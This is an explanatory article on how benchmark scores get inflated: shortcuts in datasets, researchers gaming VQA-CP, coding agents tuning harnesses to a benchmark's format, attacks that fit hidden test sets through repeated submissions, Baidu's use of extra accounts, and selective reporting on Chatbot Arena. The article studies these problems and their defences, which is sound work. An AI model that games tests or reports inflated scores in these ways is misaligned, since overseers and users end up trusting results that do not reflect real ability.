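A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline scores at chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by modifying SNLI. They made three copies of every item and labelled one entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. They then replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A typical item has the premise "Entailment", the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" and the label entailment.

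Each hypothesis appears with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance. A model given both sentences can score 100% by reading the answer from the premise. The dataset passes the hypothesis-only test even though the task has become trivial.

A premise-only model would catch this trick at once, so Feng and colleagues built a second version that neither half reveals. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The two together determine the label:

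| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. When the items contain only the code words, both partial-input models score at chance, but a model with the full input can score 100%.

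Shortcuts in real datasets can also span both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. When they added just the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. They describe this as solving 15% of the hard items, which are the ones the hypothesis-only model got wrong. The 15% is the net gain of 4.5 points divided by the 29.9% of items that were hard, so the model may have solved more of the hard items while losing some easy ones.

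For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the hypothesis-only model predicted entailment. With the added word "camera", the model correctly predicted contradiction. In similar training items, the premise described a child smiling at a camera. A person could not tell from the word "camera" that the boy isn't crying, so this is a shortcut. It is less clear whether the added word "train" was a shortcut when it helped the model infer that a boy was playing with toys. A train can be a toy, so some of the 4.5 points may come from legitimate information.

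A low partial-input score therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the limited model could find in the input it was given. Testing each part of the input separately would catch the copied labels but not the code words. Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every shortcut in advance, since a complete list would amount to a set of rules for solving the task.

### More than one shortcut

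A hard subset for length detects only reliance on length. Suppose a new system ignores length but relies on exclamation marks, which point to the right label in 90% of the texts, both long and short. It scores 90% overall and 90% on the items that conflict with length, so its gap is zero. Although it doesn't do the task, it beats System B, which reads the text and scores 80%, on every metric in the previous section.

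*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) criticizes VQA-CP, a well-known visual benchmark, for testing only one shortcut. The paper's replacement, VQA-VS, has several test sets, each of which breaks a different shortcut. Methods designed to counter one shortcut did not do well across all of them.

Training a model to avoid one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, much as BERT seemed to learn a new rule about passive sentences after extra training on HANS-style pairs. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object predicted the type of car. Methods that made a model rely less on one clue often made it rely more on the other. If the researchers had measured reliance on only the first clue, they would have recorded an improvement.

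The remedy is to measure all the suspected shortcuts on the same trained model. If both clues are annotated, the designer can split the test set by their combinations and look at the items on which both point to the wrong answer. That group is often tiny. If each clue is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the other, both are wrong on about 2% of the items, so the designer will usually have to make more of these items.

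### Testing on other datasets

Researchers often test a model on a dataset from another source, hoping that any shortcut will fail there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether this works for question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a given text. Their main comparison used only models trained on SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset. Five were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the others.

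They measured how much models rely on five known shortcuts. One is to pick an answer near words from the question, and another is to pick a phrase of the expected type, such as a person's name. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation set into items it can solve and items it can't, and calculated each model's percentage drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by their average drop and compared this ranking with the rankings by accuracy on six datasets.

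The Kendall correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Correlation with robustness to shortcuts | Average drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (the original source) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
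| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper gives the first two correlations as 0.87 and 0.78 in another table.)

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means the two rankings agree on about 90% of model pairs, and 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, which is little better than chance. Testing on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions was therefore much less informative about these shortcuts than an ordinary test on SQuAD. For answer length, the correlation with NaturalQuestions was −0.47, so models that did better on that dataset tended to rely more on this shortcut.

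A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring model is the most robust. Most of the agreement came from the weaker models. NewsQA had a correlation of 0.75, but the best model on it could still have an average reliance on shortcuts 23% higher than that of the most robust model.

Part of the explanation is that datasets share shortcuts. The last column of the table shows how much RoBERTa-Large relied on the same five shortcuts after being retrained on each dataset. It relied on them about five times as much after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD. A model that uses these shortcuts can score higher on a test set that also contains them.

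But shared shortcuts can't explain why some datasets are worse tests than others. TriviaQA is one of the two worst datasets to train on but the best for revealing shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect the format matters. Texts in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions contain unusual separators and references, so a test on them may mostly measure how well a model handles these.

SQuAD's own correlation of 0.70 should be read with some caution, because the researchers also measured the shortcuts on SQuAD. A designer who already knows the shortcut should still split the test set by it, and check that a new dataset detects it before using that dataset as a substitute.

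### Gaming a test that reverses the training data

Researchers ended up gaming the hard set VQA-CP, in many cases probably without intending to. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about pictures, but many of the answers are easy to guess without the picture. In the original data, for instance, the answer to most questions beginning "Is there a" is yes.

VQA-CP is a new split of the VQA v2 dataset, designed to penalise such guessing. Questions are sorted into 65 types by their first few words, and each combination of question type and answer is randomly assigned to the training set or the test set. If most training questions of a certain type have the answer yes, most test questions of that type have the answer no, so a model that learned the training pattern should do badly on the test set.

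Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, noticed that anyone who knows about the reversal can exploit it. They built several deliberately useless methods to see how well they would score. One applies the same idea as the inverted length rule to a real benchmark. It ignores the picture and reads only enough of the question to identify its type. It counts how often each answer occurred with that type in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If "yes" occurred 90 times and "no" 10 times, it answers "no" nine times out of ten.

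Another method uses an ordinary trained model but forbids it to give the answer it considers most likely. A third, more like the published methods, also trains the model on questions paired with random pictures and penalises it for answering those correctly. The table compares them on the VQA-CP test set and on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the pattern is not reversed:

| Method | Yes/no, test | Yes/no, held out | All, test | All, held out |
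|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 79.5 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.3 | 55.4 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary model, top answer forbidden | 82.4 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Random pictures, strong penalty | 83.9 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

On the yes/no test questions, the best published method in the comparison scored 72.8%, and random guessing beat it by more than 10 points. Random guessing also had the highest score to date on questions about numbers, 49.3% compared with 31.1%, but it scored only 0.02% on questions with many possible answers. Blocking the ordinary model's top-scoring answer raised its overall score, which is absurd for a test of understanding.

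Teney and colleagues identified three common practices that let such methods look successful:

1. Researchers designed their methods around the known construction of the test. Some used the same question types that had defined the split.
2. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This could introduce the reversal even if nobody had planned to exploit it.
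3. To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, researchers retrained it on VQA v2 and tested the new copy there.

The third practice, retraining on VQA v2, hid the accuracy lost through the other two. VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so yes and no are about equally common and there is little pattern to reverse. With the strong penalty, the random-picture method scores 10.5 points below the ordinary model on the held-out VQA-CP questions, but only 2.7 points below it after retraining on VQA v2. The smaller gap makes the method seem to lose little accuracy, but it was measured on a different trained model.

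Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of data. They also recommend focusing on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, because guessing rarely works there. The second recommendation matters even if the organisers average the test and held-out scores. Across all questions, the average correctly ranks the ordinary model above the inverted guesser, at 51.8 to 28.1. On yes/no questions alone, the guesser would still score higher, at 69.3 to 61.2.

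The benchmark's design was also at fault, because a test that exactly reverses the training pattern is as predictable as one that preserves it. Teney and colleagues suggest using several test sets with different kinds and degrees of change, so that no single adjustment helps on all of them. Inverting the training pattern would not help either on a test set whose answers are unrelated to the question type.

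### Tuning an agent's software to a benchmark's format

The same problem can arise without retraining a model. An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Developers can now have a coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly to raise a benchmark score. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what these rewrites exploit.

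Developers usually check a tuned harness on tasks held out during tuning. This detects a rule that works for only one task, such as opening a particular file when a particular question appears, but not a rule that exploits something all the tasks share. In OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, statements such as "in thousands of dollars" come directly before a table 95.2% of the time. A harness that always looks there for the unit will do well on the held-out questions too, but might fail on documents with a different layout.

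Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the tasks and answers fixed and change how the benchmark presents them. A change in format may also affect the original harness, so they compare gains instead of raw scores:

gain = score of the tuned harness − score of the original harness

lost gain = gain in the published format − gain in the changed format

A second coding agent, the Challenger, looks for a change that erases as much of the gain as possible. Automatic checks reject any change that alters a task or its answer, and the researchers confirm the effect on fresh tasks. Their tuning method, CHASE, then requires later versions of the harness to keep most of their gain under every confirmed change.

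In the first round on OfficeQA, the tuned harness was 8.2 points better than the original on 49 questions. After the Challenger changed the format of the search results, it was 5.1 points worse. The swing is between six and seven questions, so it suggests a problem but doesn't measure it precisely.

The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark with shortcuts that the researchers planted and could remove. HarnessEvolve in the table is an existing tuning method that checks its changes on held-out tasks:

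| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

With the shortcuts present, HarnessEvolve gains 11.7 points over the original harness and CHASE gains 5.3. Without them, HarnessEvolve gains only 3.0 points, which could be due to chance, while CHASE gains 23.1. A ranking by the published score would have put HarnessEvolve first.

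A small lost gain doesn't mean that an agent is free of shortcuts. The measure subtracts the original harness's score each time, so it includes only the reliance on shortcuts that tuning added. Even before tuning, the original harness falls by 67 points when the shortcuts disappear, and CHASE still falls by 49.

Zhu and colleagues also tuned harnesses on the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2 and kept 21 of its 51 tasks for the final test. When they changed the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tool output, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 points to 3.8, while CHASE's fell from 11.4 to 10.5. The test had five runs per task, so HarnessEvolve's 4.8-point drop amounts to five runs out of 105. The 95% intervals around the individual scores are about 30 points wide.

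The comparison also favours CHASE because its final harness had to keep its gain under this same change, while HarnessEvolve had no such requirement. A fairer test would use a change that neither method had encountered. A separate OfficeQA collection comes closer, since neither method was tuned on it. There CHASE scored 30.4%, the original harness 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. The difference between CHASE and HarnessEvolve is statistically significant, but CHASE's gain of about three points over the original harness on 90 questions is too small to show how much the tuning helped.

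## How can entrants fit a hidden test set through repeated submissions, and what stops them?

Entrants can't see the answers in a hidden test set, but each score they get back reveals something about those answers. Suppose an entrant labels 1,000 texts positive or negative and gets a score of 52.0%. They then change the first label and submit again. If the score rises to 52.1%, the new label is right, and if it falls to 51.9%, the old one was. By repeating this for each label, the entrant can learn every answer in about 1,000 submissions without reading any of the texts.

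Adaptive overfitting means fitting a hidden test set through the scores returned for earlier submissions. It can happen unintentionally. A researcher who tries 200 versions of a model and keeps every change that raises the score will keep some changes only because they happen to suit those test items.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs far fewer submissions than changing one answer at a time. For a task with two possible answers, it works as follows:

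1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept sets give, and submit the result.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, purely by luck. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so its score on the same n items is higher than that of a typical kept set. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain over 50% is at least of the order of √(k/n), with probability 2/3. A normal approximation gives the constant:

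apparent accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 0.225 × √(k/n), while the gain is small

For example, an entrant could submit 100 sets of random answers for 1,000 texts with two possible labels. The sets would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. About 50 of them would score above 50%, and these would average 51.3%. The majority vote of those 50 sets would be right on about 57% of the test texts, but still on only about half of any new texts.

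The same calculation, without the small-gain shortcut, gives these apparent accuracies:

| Hidden items | 100 submissions | 400 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 68% | 82% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 64% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 54% | 57% |

Simply picking the best of 1,000 random sets would give only about 55% on 1,000 items, compared with 71% for the vote.

Suppose the organisers return a separate score for the 150 conflicting texts in the earlier example. As the first row shows, an entrant can then reach the 60% minimum on those texts with about 30 random submissions, without knowing which texts are in the subset. Organisers who rank entries by a hard subset can avoid this by withholding the subset score until the competition ends.

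Rounding scores gives little protection unless the rounding is very coarse. The proof still holds if each returned score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 items. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, rounded to 0.00001 at the time.

Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The majority vote appeared to do much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000.

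### The Ladder

An ordinary leaderboard returns a new score for every submission, however small the difference from the last one. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm withholds most of these scores. Let R be the error rate on display and η the margin by which a submission has to improve on it:

1. Start with no score on display (R₀ = ∞).
2. When submission t arrives, calculate its error on the test set, E(t).
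3. If E(t) < R(t−1) − η, display E(t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, display R(t−1) again.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and the leaderboard shows an accuracy of 80%. An entrant whose system scores 81.4% will see 81%, but one whose system scores 80.7% or 45% will still see 80%.

This defeats the random attack because most random submissions no longer return useful information. Among 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight would beat every earlier one, even with no required margin, so the attacker has only a few to combine.

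The general proof extends this idea to any strategy. With a margin of η, the displayed score can improve only about 1/η times, and each new value is one of about 1/η possibilities. The feedback can therefore take relatively few courses, which limits the systems an entrant could end up submitting in response. Ordinary statistical bounds can then cover all of them at once. For k submissions and a suitable η, the guarantee is that, with high probability,

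max over t ≤ k of |B(t) − R(t)| ≤ O((log(kn)/n)^(1/3))

where B(t) is the lowest true error among the first t submissions. In words, the displayed error always stays close to the true error of the entrant's best system so far, no matter how the entrant chose what to submit. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with its square root. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

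The Ladder doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every submission. Earlier work suggests that no efficient algorithm could do so once an entrant has made many more than n² submissions.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, even with the best choice of η, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the final displayed score is within about 22 points of the true score. The random attack would distort an ordinary leaderboard of that size by only 11 points. However, the Ladder's bound rises only to about 26 points for a million submissions, which would be enough for an entrant on an ordinary leaderboard to learn every answer. The Ladder's error in the simulation was also much smaller than the bound, and no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of k random submissions.

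### What the Ladder costs honest entrants

An honest entrant loses feedback on small improvements. If a change raises accuracy by half a point and the margin is 1 point, the displayed score doesn't change, and the entrant can't tell the improvement from a failed experiment. Small gains eventually show up, because each submission is compared with the last displayed score, and two or three gains together can exceed the margin.

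Choosing the margin is difficult before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically:

margin = s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference in error between the new submission and the displayed one. Requiring this margin is roughly a paired significance test at the 15% level. With 1,000 texts, if exactly one of the two submissions is right on 60 of them, the margin is about 0.8 points, so a 1-point improvement will appear. If that number is 120, the margin rises to 1.1 points and the same improvement will not appear.

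Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with this version of the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams that had predicted the quality of photographs. The final ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the only change in the top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but the competition had little overfitting, so the rerun didn't test how well the Ladder protects against it. A rerun also can't show whether the teams would have built worse systems with less feedback.

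The Ladder can fail badly on small test sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) studied biomedical competitions, where data are often scarce. In the paper's attack, the entrant has to predict a number from many features and tries one feature at a time. The entrant keeps the feature from the submission that last improved the displayed score, then tries adding each remaining feature in turn, and repeats the process.

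They simulated this with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome and 120 samples split about equally between training, the leaderboard and the final test. After ten rounds, the squared error shown on the leaderboard fell to about 0.4, but the true error was still about 1, no better than always predicting the average. The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, so even a loose limit on submissions would stop it.

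One remedy, LadderBoot, displays the average score over several random resamples of the test items instead of the actual score, which makes it harder for entrants to see which features helped. Using more resamples makes the displayed score more precise for both honest entrants and attackers.

### Private test sets and limited submissions

Most competitions rely on simpler defences. Kaggle divides the hidden test set into public and private parts, mixed together so that entrants can't tell which items are in which part. Entrants submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the deadline. Kaggle then ranks them by their private score.

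In the random attack, the entrant's answers on the private part remain random, so a high public score does not improve the private score. An honest entrant who overfits the public part will also drop in the private ranking relative to one who doesn't. The public leaderboard can still be misleading while the competition runs, and splitting the test set leaves fewer items for each score.

A private test set also becomes less reliable if organisers keep reporting scores on it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The formula for random answers doesn't apply here, because a random answer to such a puzzle is almost never right. Although the scores were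 spread across many entrants, 100 tasks is a very small set to reuse so often.

Submission limits reduce the feedback each entrant gets, but the protection a daily limit gives depends on the total number of submissions it allows. At five a day for three months, an entrant can make 450 submissions, which is enough to reach about 65% on 1,000 two-choice items using only random answers and the scores they receive.

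Some recent competitions limit submissions and also change the test set partway through. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to extract patients' symptoms from medical articles. In Phase A, teams could submit up to five times a day on 20 articles. Phase B, which decided the ranking, used 100 other articles and allowed three submissions a day. The answers stayed hidden in both phases.

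The best score fell from 80.7 in Phase A to 73.9 in Phase B, probably because the Phase B articles were harder rather than because of adaptive overfitting. The organisers' baseline, which they had not tuned on the competition's data, fell just as much, from 72.5 to 65.5. Any competition with two phases could publish an untuned baseline to distinguish these explanations with little effort.

Phase B is less protected than Kaggle's private set, because teams could submit repeatedly on the articles that decided the ranking. The third-placed team says an iterative correction step raised its score from 69.8 to 71.7, its final Phase B result. That 1.9-point gain is large compared with the 2.6 points between second and tenth place. The correction may have really improved the system, but a team that chooses among versions by their test scores will also benefit from luck.

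Organisers can also limit submissions in the final test phase. *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025), a competition on understanding idioms, allowed five to discourage "gaming", and each team could then select its best result. Five submissions are far too few for the random attack, but the main task's English test had only 15 items, so choosing the best of five can still raise a team's score by chance. If five systems are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 91% on average.

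The competition also had a larger evaluation set, and the rankings on the two sets differed considerably. On the English version with images, the fourth-placed team's score fell from 87% on the 15 test items to 48% on the larger set, while the fifth-placed team's fell only from 87% to 81%. In Portuguese, the winner got all 13 test items right but scored 45% on the larger set.

One explanation is luck on a tiny test. Another is that the larger set included expressions from the training data, but with the other meaning. For example, "elbow grease" was idiomatic in training and literal in the larger set. A system that had memorised each expression's meaning in training would get these items wrong, so they are conflicting items for that shortcut.

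### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

Submission limits only work if organisers can tell who is submitting. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual competition, let each team submit to its test server twice a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a period in which the limit allowed about 47 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

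The organisers said that a team could gain from so many tests by picking the best of many similar systems, which gives "a small but potentially significant advantage", and by using the results to decide what to work on next. They told the team that its published results were not directly comparable with others', and asked it not to submit for 12 months.

Ren Wu, who signed the team's message, apologised for exceeding the limit and called it a mistake. AIwire (2015) later reported that Baidu had held an inquiry and dismissed him. Wu told AIwire that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

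Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder, because an entrant can combine the feedback from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. By this estimate, 30 accounts would require a test set about 30 times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team, so that extra accounts bring no advantage.

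### How much adaptive overfitting happens in practice?

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared each submission's public score with its private score. Entrants had seen only the public scores, so adaptive overfitting should make those scores too high.

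"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little sign that Kaggle entrants had overfit the public test sets. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and about as often negative as positive. The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items, and its two scores were nearly identical even for the top tenth of submissions. Overfitting was possible, since if a single entrant had made all those submissions at random on a two-choice task of that size, the majority vote would have gained about 8 points, but the entrants' ordinary work didn't produce it.

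Five of the 34 competitions had larger differences, and each had another problem:

- One did not split its public and private items at random.
- One had about 4,000 items, but they came from only seven people.
- One had a public test set of only 90 items.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 items.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but they note that a reliable recommendation needs more research.

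A stricter test did find some irregularities. It compared the differences between public and private scores with those expected from a random split. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, large differences were more common than expected. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect from mild overfitting. However, the test assumes each submission had its own random split, and with very large test sets even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For the top submissions in the four competitions, the differences were no more than about a point.

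*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) also concludes that models on Kaggle generalise well on average, although it was written for a hackathon and is not peer-reviewed.

The lack of overfitting might have several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers use a test set only to check whether their latest system is clearly better than their previous best. If they ignore smaller differences, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

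Roelofs and colleagues also cite theoretical work on the similarity between models. If 1,000 submissions make mostly the same mistakes, they reveal much less about the hidden answers than 1,000 random ones. The photo competition fits this explanation, since its best submissions failed on roughly the same items. Other work they cite suggests that tasks with many possible answers are harder to overfit, because a random guess is rarely right and its score reveals less.

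Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the use of a test set makes results more reliable at all. They can't settle this with their data, because Kaggle already limited submissions and ranked entrants by private scores. Entrants who knew the public score would not count had little reason to game it. The study is good evidence that ordinary work under Kaggle's rules causes little adaptive overfitting, but it doesn't show what would happen without those rules.

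### Hardt's view of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

Researchers made the mistake of ignoring statisticians' advice to lock test sets in a vault, and instead put them on the internet and used them repeatedly. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and he credits them with a central part in the progress of the 2010s.

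Hardt's account supports using benchmarks to rank models more than using them to measure what models can do. The abstract of his book lists the main objections to benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and that scores give a distorted picture of ability, especially when people are compared with machines. A ranking can still be accurate if these distortions affect all the models about equally.

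The same reasoning may explain a labelling result from his research group. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, when annotators are unreliable, benchmarks do best to collect only one label per item. Several labels per item would make each answer more reliable, but the same effort could label more items. This advice suits an average over the whole test set better than a score on a hard subset, where wrong labels tend to be more common. The group also proved that dynamic benchmarks, which keep adding items that current models fail, can stop making progress after a few rounds.

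Shortcuts distort some models' scores more than others'. Keeping the test set private doesn't help, because System A would still lead System B on new texts from the same source.

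## What stops entrants from exploiting a competition's selection and scoring rules?

An entrant can also raise a score without learning anything about the hidden answers. A competition's rules determine which attempts count, how missing answers affect the score, whether repeats earn credit and which metric decides the ranking. Entrants can exploit each of these rules, and submission limits and private test sets prevent only some of these exploits.

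### Publishing only the best of many attempts

Choosing the best of several equally good versions of a model inflates the published score, just as choosing the best of several submissions does. For n versions with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of s,

average published score = true score + c(n) × s

where c(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, c(n) is about 2.0.

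*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena, examined Arena contests from January to March 2025. It identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Google had 10 and Reka, a smaller company, had one. Including Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, Meta had 43. Developers could see how their variants scored and did not have to publish the results. The researchers had no access to these private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained.

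To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, roughly what one would expect from 1,000 votes. The formula then gives:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In Arena points |
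|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of contests, a small advantage that can still change a ranking. A developer whose models are 15 points weaker than a rival's would, on average, appear 7 points stronger if it published only the best of 27.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' scores differ by no more than the expected noise, but choosing the highest-scoring version exploits that noise. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes. Tripling the table's vote count would cut the standard error to about 6 points and the inflation to about 14, so the two sides' estimates are closer than they seem.

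The study's simulation is less convincing. It reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions never lowers the expected maximum. LMArena also objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, which matters because the gain is proportional to the spread.

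Real variants are rarely identical, though. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, each slightly better on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. More votes would reduce the part of this gap due to luck, but not the part due to differences between the versions. LMArena considers selecting among variants useful because it helps developers find their best model. That holds if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other users, but it may just have a more appealing style, which style control only partly corrects.

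Private tests also give developers data. Cohere's share of the test prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, a model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the researchers raised the share of Arena data in its training mixture from 0% to 70%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to human votes on Arena.

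The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. The study describes it as an unstated policy for preferred companies and found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even when every developer has the same permission, large companies use private testing more because they have more variants to test.

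The study recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy LMArena published in September 2025 applies more widely. Under it, the score of any model first tested anonymously is preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes after release. The policy sets no fixed limit on variants, and private results still go only to the developer.

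Fresh votes reduce the inflation that comes from picking the highest-scoring variant, because the developer could not have used them to make the choice. Suppose the best of 27 variants has 1,000 private votes and a score 22 points too high. The excess falls to about 7 points if LMArena adds 2,000 fresh votes and counts all 3,000, and it disappears if LMArena counts only the fresh votes. Neither method removes a real advantage in pleasing Arena's voters, and readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

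### Leaving out difficult cases

Another way to select is to submit answers only for the easy test items. Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization*, studied competitions in which programs outline organs or tumours in medical scans. The usual metric is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the program's outline matches an expert's:

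Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area inside the program's outline + area inside the expert's)

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and most competitions rank entrants by their average score over the test images. If the organisers ignore missing results, an entrant can raise this average by withholding their worst results.

For example, suppose an entrant scores 0.90 on eight images and 0.30 on two others, while a rival scores 0.85 on all ten. The rival has the higher mean, 0.85 to 0.78. If the entrant withholds its two bad results and the organisers average only what was submitted, the images that were hard for the entrant no longer count towards its score, and it wins by 0.90 to 0.85.

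Reinke and colleagues tested whether entrants could win by leaving out their worst results, using 50 tasks from competitions held in 2015. They deleted every result with a Dice coefficient below 0.5 from one algorithm at a time and recalculated the ranking. This would have moved 25% of the 396 non-winning algorithms into first place. In 8% of the tasks, every entrant could have won this way, including the one in last place. Deleting only the worst 5% of results would still have put 11% of the non-winners first.

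The researchers used the experts' outlines to find the bad results, which an entrant could not do, but they argue that an entrant would recognise such poor outlines by eye. This is plausible for outlines with a Dice coefficient below 0.5, but less plausible for identifying exactly the worst 5%. The experiment shows how entrants could have cheated, but it is not evidence that anyone did. Still, 17% of the 445 algorithms lacked results for some images, with 16% of results missing on average and 73% in the most extreme case.

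Few competitions clearly prohibited entrants from exploiting their selection and scoring rules. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues reviewed 549 tasks from 150 competitions in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) and found that 82% gave no information about how they handled missing results.

The simplest remedy is to give each missing result the worst possible score, which is 0 for the Dice coefficient. The entrant in the example would then average 0.72 after withholding the two results, compared with 0.78 after submitting everything. Entrants can never raise their average by omitting results under this rule, because no submitted result can score below 0.

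Some metrics have no worst possible value to assign to a missing result. One is the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point. Organisers can instead rank the entrants on each image, put anyone with a missing result last, and average the ranks, but Maier-Hein and colleagues found rankings more stable when organisers average the scores first and rank afterwards. Organisers can also set a penalty in advance, such as the length of the image's diagonal, which no distance within the image can exceed.

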